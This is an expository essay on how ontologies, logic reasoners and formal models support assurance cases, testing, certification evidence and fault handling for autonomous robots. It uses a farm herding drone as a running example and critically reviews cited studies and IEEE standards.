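Checking that a label still matches the controller is one of many checks an agent needs before people can justifiably rely on it. In safety-critical industries, engineers often organise these checks into an *assurance case*. They claim that the system has a required property, argue that this claim follows from smaller claims, and support the smallest claims with evidence such as test results.

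Suppose a farmer wants to use a herding drone where people also work. The main claim might be that the drone never enters a zone of the farm while a person is in it. The argument could rest on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- **The drone checks every zone before entering.** Engineers analyse the code and the logs of test flights.
- **The check detects anyone who is there.** Volunteers stand in the open, lie in long grass and sit in vehicles while the drone looks for them.
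- **The drone leaves if someone walks in.** Volunteers walk in from different directions.

A careful reviewer would notice that none of the three claims covers a drone that drifts into this zone after its motor fails over the next one.

Finding such gaps is slow. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the arguments and evidence are mostly in natural language, so people have to work out what each statement means and whether the evidence is relevant. An ontology could help with this, and perhaps with testing and with handling faults during a mission. It can't establish that the drone's camera detects a person in long grass, because that requires testing the camera on a real person in long grass.

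### Requirements with a shared vocabulary

If one engineer's definition of a "zone" includes the air above the ground and another's doesn't, a drone that must stay out of the zone could pass the second engineer's tests and still fly 3 metres above someone's head. An ontology can give both engineers the same definition.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats trustworthiness itself in a similar way in its framework for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Balduccini, Griffor and colleagues applied an ontology and a reasoner to the framework in *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). *Specifying and Reasoning about CPS through the Lens of the NIST CPS Framework* (2022) describes a version in which security is a subconcern of trustworthiness, and cybersecurity is a subconcern of security.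 Engineers address each concern with a combination of properties.

For the herding drone, one such property might be that it accepts commands only from registered controllers. The engineers could also add a rule that a concern is unmet whenever one of its properties or subconcerns is unmet. If a test then showed that the drone accepts commands from an unregistered phone, the reasoner would derive that cybersecurity, security and trustworthiness are all unmet. In a system with hundreds of properties, this would quickly show which parts of the assurance case a failed test affects.

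However, the reasoner takes the list of concerns as given. If nobody listed motor failure, the drone could meet every listed concern and still fall on someone. Balduccini and colleagues support their approach with one worked example, which they say gives developers and operators additional insights. One example can't establish how often the method finds problems engineers would otherwise miss.

A logic program can also check whether the evidence fits the claim. The 2024 work on assurance cases extracts the objects, properties and environment from each statement, then uses a logic-programming system to prove whether the case meets certain conditions. If the farmer's claim covers flights at night but all the trials took place by day, a rule that compares environments could detect the mismatch. *OntoGSN* (2025) provides an ontology for managing and extending whole assurance cases. The ontology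 is based on Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram such cases.

### Scenarios for testing

Developers of automated vehicles use ontologies to decide what to test. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) explains that they test so much in simulation because exhaustive testing on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. Engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail. For the herding drone, the broadest description might be "someone walks into the zone while the drone is there". A more detailed one would give the walker's speed as 0.5 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario has exact values, so the person might enter from the north at 1.4 metres per second.

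An ontology can help software generate plausible scenarios by limiting how the things in them can interact. In *GraphSCENE* (2024), a user requests a type of dangerous traffic scenario. The software takes a set of road users and fixed structures and adds every relation between them that the ontology allows. A trained model then predicts which of these relations belong in the requested scenario, and a simulator displays the result.

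The idea goes back at least to *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (2017). *Contextual Reasoning for Scene Generation* (2023) describes a prototype that varies a scene by adding or deleting objects. Its ontology contains more than 3 million axioms about over 100 scenes and 50,000 objects.

The number of axioms is a poor guide to how useful the tests are. The prototype's ontology covers 41 concepts, so most of the axioms presumably record details of particular scenes. A better measure would be how many faults the generated scenarios expose, compared with an equal number of scenarios written by engineers or chosen at random. RoadLogic would be another good comparison, since it generates scenarios from logical descriptions without an ontology.

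An ontology can also cause tests to miss a fault. If the ontology has no concept for a person lying down, the software will never generate a scenario that includes such a person. The danger is greater if the drone uses the same ontology to interpret what its camera detects, because the tests will then leave out the cases that the drone can't handle.

### Certification evidence in RACK

The best-developed system for organising evidence comes from aviation, where an expert must review evidence about an aircraft's software before it can enter service. The evidence can include thousands of requirements, designs and tests from many suppliers, in different formats. Tools for building assurance cases still left much of this work to people. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) describes NASA's attempt to automate more of it.

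DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) under its Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme. RACK stores evidence as short statements that each link two items, and an ontology determines which links make sense. For example, a requirement can govern a component, and a test can verify a requirement. *DesCert* (2022) describes how one team recorded its requirements, test cases and proofs in RACK, along with the activity that produced each item and the items it came from.

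An evaluator can then query RACK for every requirement that has no passed test. If the drone's developers never tested whether it leaves when someone walks in, that requirement will appear in the results. A spreadsheet would be enough for 12 requirements, but the shared structure saves a great deal of searching when there are 10,000 from five suppliers.

RACK can load 2.5 million statements and check their format and links in under 15 minutes, and at least six other teams in the programme connected their own tools to it. So it can handle a large project's evidence, and engineers from different organisations were willing to use it. Neither figure measures whether evaluators make better or faster decisions with RACK.

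RACK also can't determine whether a test was any good. If all the volunteers stood on bare ground in orange jackets, the database will still show that the drone passed its test for detecting people.

### Faults during a mission

In the earlier example, an engineer used a record of named actions to find a fault in "singling" after the dog had entered the target area. Some robots use an ontology to deal with faults during a mission. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 articles on robots that use ontologies to select, adapt or plan their actions.

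One of the systems, TOMASys, detects a faulty component, identifies which of the robot's functions depend on it and looks for an alternative. Suppose the herding drone's thermal camera fails. An ontology might record that the ordinary camera can also detect people, but only in daylight. The drone could then keep working until dusk, and the farmer could read why it stopped. *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (2026) continues this research with a method for planning changes to a robot's task and its architecture together.

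A robot has to detect a fault before it can recover from it, but few of the systems in the survey focus on detection. Aguado and colleagues' tables cover 16 systems for navigation, social and industrial robots, and 12 of them have no entry for prediction and monitoring. One of the other four, a plant for recycling circuit boards, compares the result of each action with the expected state and replans if they differ.

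Aguado and colleagues also found that task descriptions usually leave out the performance that users expect. Without that information, a robot can't recognise that it is doing a job too slowly or too dangerously. They found that most systems can explain themselves, "at least in a shallow form", but that the benefit depends on whether the person can understand the explanation.

Aguado and colleagues call ontologies a valuable asset for robot autonomy, but their survey compares what the systems can represent and do, not how often the robots fail. Even the performance figures can be hard to apply. One system's developers measured the speed of reasoning about 52,000 elements of an indoor environment but, according to the survey, did not describe how this affects planning.

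A lack of software tools is no longer an obstacle. In 2018, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* found little evidence of tools for using ontologies with autonomous robots. Aguado and colleagues have since listed several, including a package that connects a logic language to ROS, the most common software framework for robots.

### Three IEEE standards

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has three that bear on this subject. All three have 2021 in their official designations.

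| Standard | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| IEEE 1872.2, on autonomous robotics | An ontology of the hardware and software components that give a robot or group of robots autonomy |
| IEEE 7007, on ethically driven robots | Ontologies of norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and handling ethical violations |
| IEEE 7001, on transparency | Levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts |

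IEEE 1872.2 extends an earlier standard, IEEE 1872, whose core ontology defines what a robot is. A further extension covers reasoning about several robots. *From Ontology Conformance to Admissible Reconfiguration* (2026) cites it as P1872.3, where the "P" marks an unfinished project.

A shared standard could help a farmer who buys drones from two makers, but it doesn't guarantee that the drones will classify things the same way. Aguado and colleagues point out that the core ontology gives only necessary conditions for its ambiguous terms. It might require every robot to be a device, for example, without specifying what makes a device a robot. One maker could then classify an automatic gate as a robot and the other might not, yet both would comply with the standard.

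IEEE 7001 deals most directly with what a farmer would notice. One of its higher levels requires that users can ask a system what it would do in a given situation. The standard lets assessors test whether a system offers this, but leaves the method to the system's designers, who could use an ontology, a simulation or a language model.

A published standard is evidence that a group of experts agreed on its contents. Determining whether robots that follow it cause fewer accidents would require accident records or controlled trials.

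### A zone with nobody on record

An ontology can also contribute to an accident. Suppose the drone's knowledge base includes a rule that the drone may enter a zone if nobody is there. The knowledge base gets people's positions from their phones. A farmhand is working in Zone 4, but her phone battery is flat, so the knowledge base has no record of anyone there.

The drone's decision depends on how its reasoner treats missing facts. Prolog, the logic language that Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used for some of their rules, makes the *closed-world assumption*, which means it treats any statement it can't derive as false. If the drone's reasoner works this way and can't derive that anyone is in Zone 4, it treats the zone as empty, and the drone flies in.

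An OWL reasoner makes the *open-world assumption*, so it would treat the missing fact as unknown. It couldn't conclude that Zone 4 is empty, so it couldn't conclude that the drone may enter.

| What the knowledge base contains | Closed-world conclusion | Open-world conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A person is in Zone 4 | Not empty | Not empty |
| Zone 4 is empty | Empty | Empty |
| Nothing about people in Zone 4 | Empty | Unknown |

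The open-world assumption alone doesn't make the drone safe, because safety also depends on what the controller does when the answer is "unknown". If engineers programmed it to enter a zone unless the reasoner forbids it, the drone flies in. If they programmed it to wait for permission, it may wait indefinitely, because phones can report where people are but not that a zone is empty.

The closed-world assumption can also be the safe one. Aguado and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that treats every zone as restricted unless the ontology lists it as accessible. If someone builds a new office and forgets to add it to the ontology, the robot stays away from the people there, whereas a missing fact sends the farm drone towards people.

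Engineers can therefore make the farm's rule safer by requiring positive evidence that the zone is empty. For example, the rule could let the drone enter only if its camera has scanned the whole zone in the last 10 seconds and found nobody. The farmhand would still be visible to the camera if the phone's battery were flat.

The camera can miss her too. Suppose someone is in the zone on 2% of the drone's attempts to enter, and the scan misses 5% of the people who are there. In 1,000 attempts, the zone would be occupied about 20 times, and the drone would enter it about once because the reasoner would treat the mistaken "nobody found" as a fact. The 5% has to be measured in trials, and whether the resulting risk is acceptable depends on the harm the drone could do.

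### Checking the ontology itself

Suppose the farmhand's phone is working and she is sitting in a truck. The knowledge base records that she is in the truck and that the truck is in Zone 4. A person would infer that she is in Zone 4, but the reasoner can't unless someone has added an axiom that anything inside a vehicle is also where the vehicle is. Without that axiom, the ontology is consistent but incomplete, and the closed-world assumption treats her as absent from Zone 4, so the drone enters.

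A consistent ontology can also be wrong. If someone defined a person as "a human with a registered phone", a child without one would not count as a person. No axiom contradicts this definition, so the reasoner would report no error.

Consistency checking is therefore only the start of validation. Developers can also write *competency questions*, which the ontology should be able to answer. They could describe 50 situations on the farm, ask people who work there whether the drone should enter, and compare their answers with the reasoner's. The farmhands might well think of the truck. Someone who did not write the ontology should choose the situations, because developers tend to test the cases they already had in mind. The developers would repeat the test whenever they changed an axiom, because a fix for trucks could cause a new mistake with trailers.

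Advocates of ontologies can reply that people can at least review an explicit model for errors. A farmhand who reads "a person is a human with a registered phone" will probably object, but a neural network that ignores children has no written definition to check. Reading the definitions in Abbass and Hunjet's ontology was also enough to find the problem with "offset pursuing".

RACK provides some evidence that people will do this kind of review. Its developers wrote the ontology in a restricted form of English that software converts into OWL. Representatives of the programme's teams met every two weeks to discuss changes, and the developers believe the discussions would have been shallower if the teams had been reading OWL.

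The reply is weaker for large ontologies because nobody can read 3 million axioms, and a harmful combination may involve several that look harmless alone, as with the axioms that ruled out cell cultures. Reviewers can also inspect ordinary code, where the line "enter if no phone is in the zone" would expose the drone's mistake as clearly as an axiom would. A reasoner can combine many definitions, but this helps reviewers only if they examine what it derives.

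### Forecasts for 180 drone operators

Engineers could instead model one important property and use the model to predict whether the system will have it. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime in Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested this with 180 people. Each supervised a simulated group of drones that had to deliver 40 parcels in six minutes for £2,000. The drones chose their own deliveries, and the operator could vary their number between three and ten. The running cost per second was:

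cost = 0.1 × (number of drones)² + 1.3

Five drones cost £3.80 per second and ten cost £11.30, so doubling the number nearly tripled the cost.

The formal model represents each drone's position as one of a few regions and its battery as one of five levels, and assigns a rate to each change. Software simulates the rest of the mission many times from the current state. It then estimates how long the drones need for a 99% chance of delivering everything and displays this as the expected finishing time. It repeats the calculation with one more drone and with one fewer.

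Abioye and colleagues also included a sham forecast, which added a random number of seconds between 200 and 400 to the current time. They ran three experiments with 60 people each, and each participant tried both displays in their experiment.

| Displays compared | Finished in time | Finished in time, within 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None / formal forecast | 29 / 46 | 19 / 35 |
| None / random forecast | 25 / 46 | 19 / 25 |
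| Random / formal forecast | 49 / 46 | 26 / 30 |

The formal forecast helped many more people finish in time without increasing their workload, but the random forecast did this just as well. Abioye and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough that a rough hint was enough.

Another explanation is that the random forecast may have pushed operators to add drones. It never predicted a finish less than 200 seconds away, so once 160 seconds had passed, it always predicted that the operator would miss the 360-second deadline, and the display showed late forecasts in red. Operators used an average of 6.5 drones with the random forecast, compared with 5.6 with no forecast, and paid more for each delivery. Compared with the random forecast, the accurate forecast saved about £2 per delivery but did not significantly change the number of deliveries or the time taken.

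An ontology-based explanation could be false even if operators do better with it than without it. Testing a third group with a plausible but wrong explanation would help show whether accuracy matters.

There are other reasons for caution. The displays with forecasts also showed the cost of adding or removing a drone, which the plain display didn't. The operators were mostly novices, no drone broke down, and communication was perfect. The researchers discarded their trust questionnaires as unreliable, though these would have measured trust, not trustworthiness, anyway.

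The formal model is useful in an assurance case because it makes a precise prediction that engineers can compare with what happens. An ontology rarely makes predictions that are so easy to check. Abioye and colleagues, for example, found in earlier trials that the drones' timing didn't follow the pattern such formal models normally assume, so they changed the model.

But a precise prediction still depends on how its terms are defined. In the experiment, a parcel counted as delivered when the drone reached its coordinates. A hospital waiting for blood would also want to know that somebody had received it. An ontology could make this difference explicit, and the formal model could estimate how long each kind of delivery would take. The experiment didn't test that combination or compare the model with an ontology.

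### Explanations that people can contest

A dashboard can meet a formal requirement for explanations by displaying confidence scores and reasons, without giving operators a real way to verify, contest or correct a classification. Longo (2026) warns of this "transparency fallacy" in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethical literature on teams of people and drone swarms in disasters.

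For example, a drone might classify an earthquake victim as low priority because her heart rate is normal. Longo cites research in which drones' heart-rate estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and a third of the recordings gave no usable estimate. An operator who doubts the reading needs to see the footage, correct the record and have the correction change the victim's priority. The operator also needs the time and authority to do so. Otherwise, Longo argues, the person nearest the system may take the blame for faults that other people built into it.

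An ontology could help with part of this, because if the operator marks the heart rate as unreliable, the reasoner can withdraw every conclusion that depended on it, including the low priority. Text that a language model had already written would stay on the screen until something replaced it. Even with an ontology, the designers have to provide a way to make the correction, and someone has to test whether operators use it correctly under pressure.

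The choice of categories also matters. Longo describes a remote triage system with a separate "violet" category for people whose death a drone can't ethically establish from the air. Without that category, the software might have to label them either living or dead, and rescuers could give up on someone who was still alive. The herding drone could have a similar category, "not checked", for zones it hasn't scanned recently. When the farmhand's phone battery went flat, the farmer would see Zone 4 marked "not checked" instead of "empty", and could call the drone back until somebody had looked.
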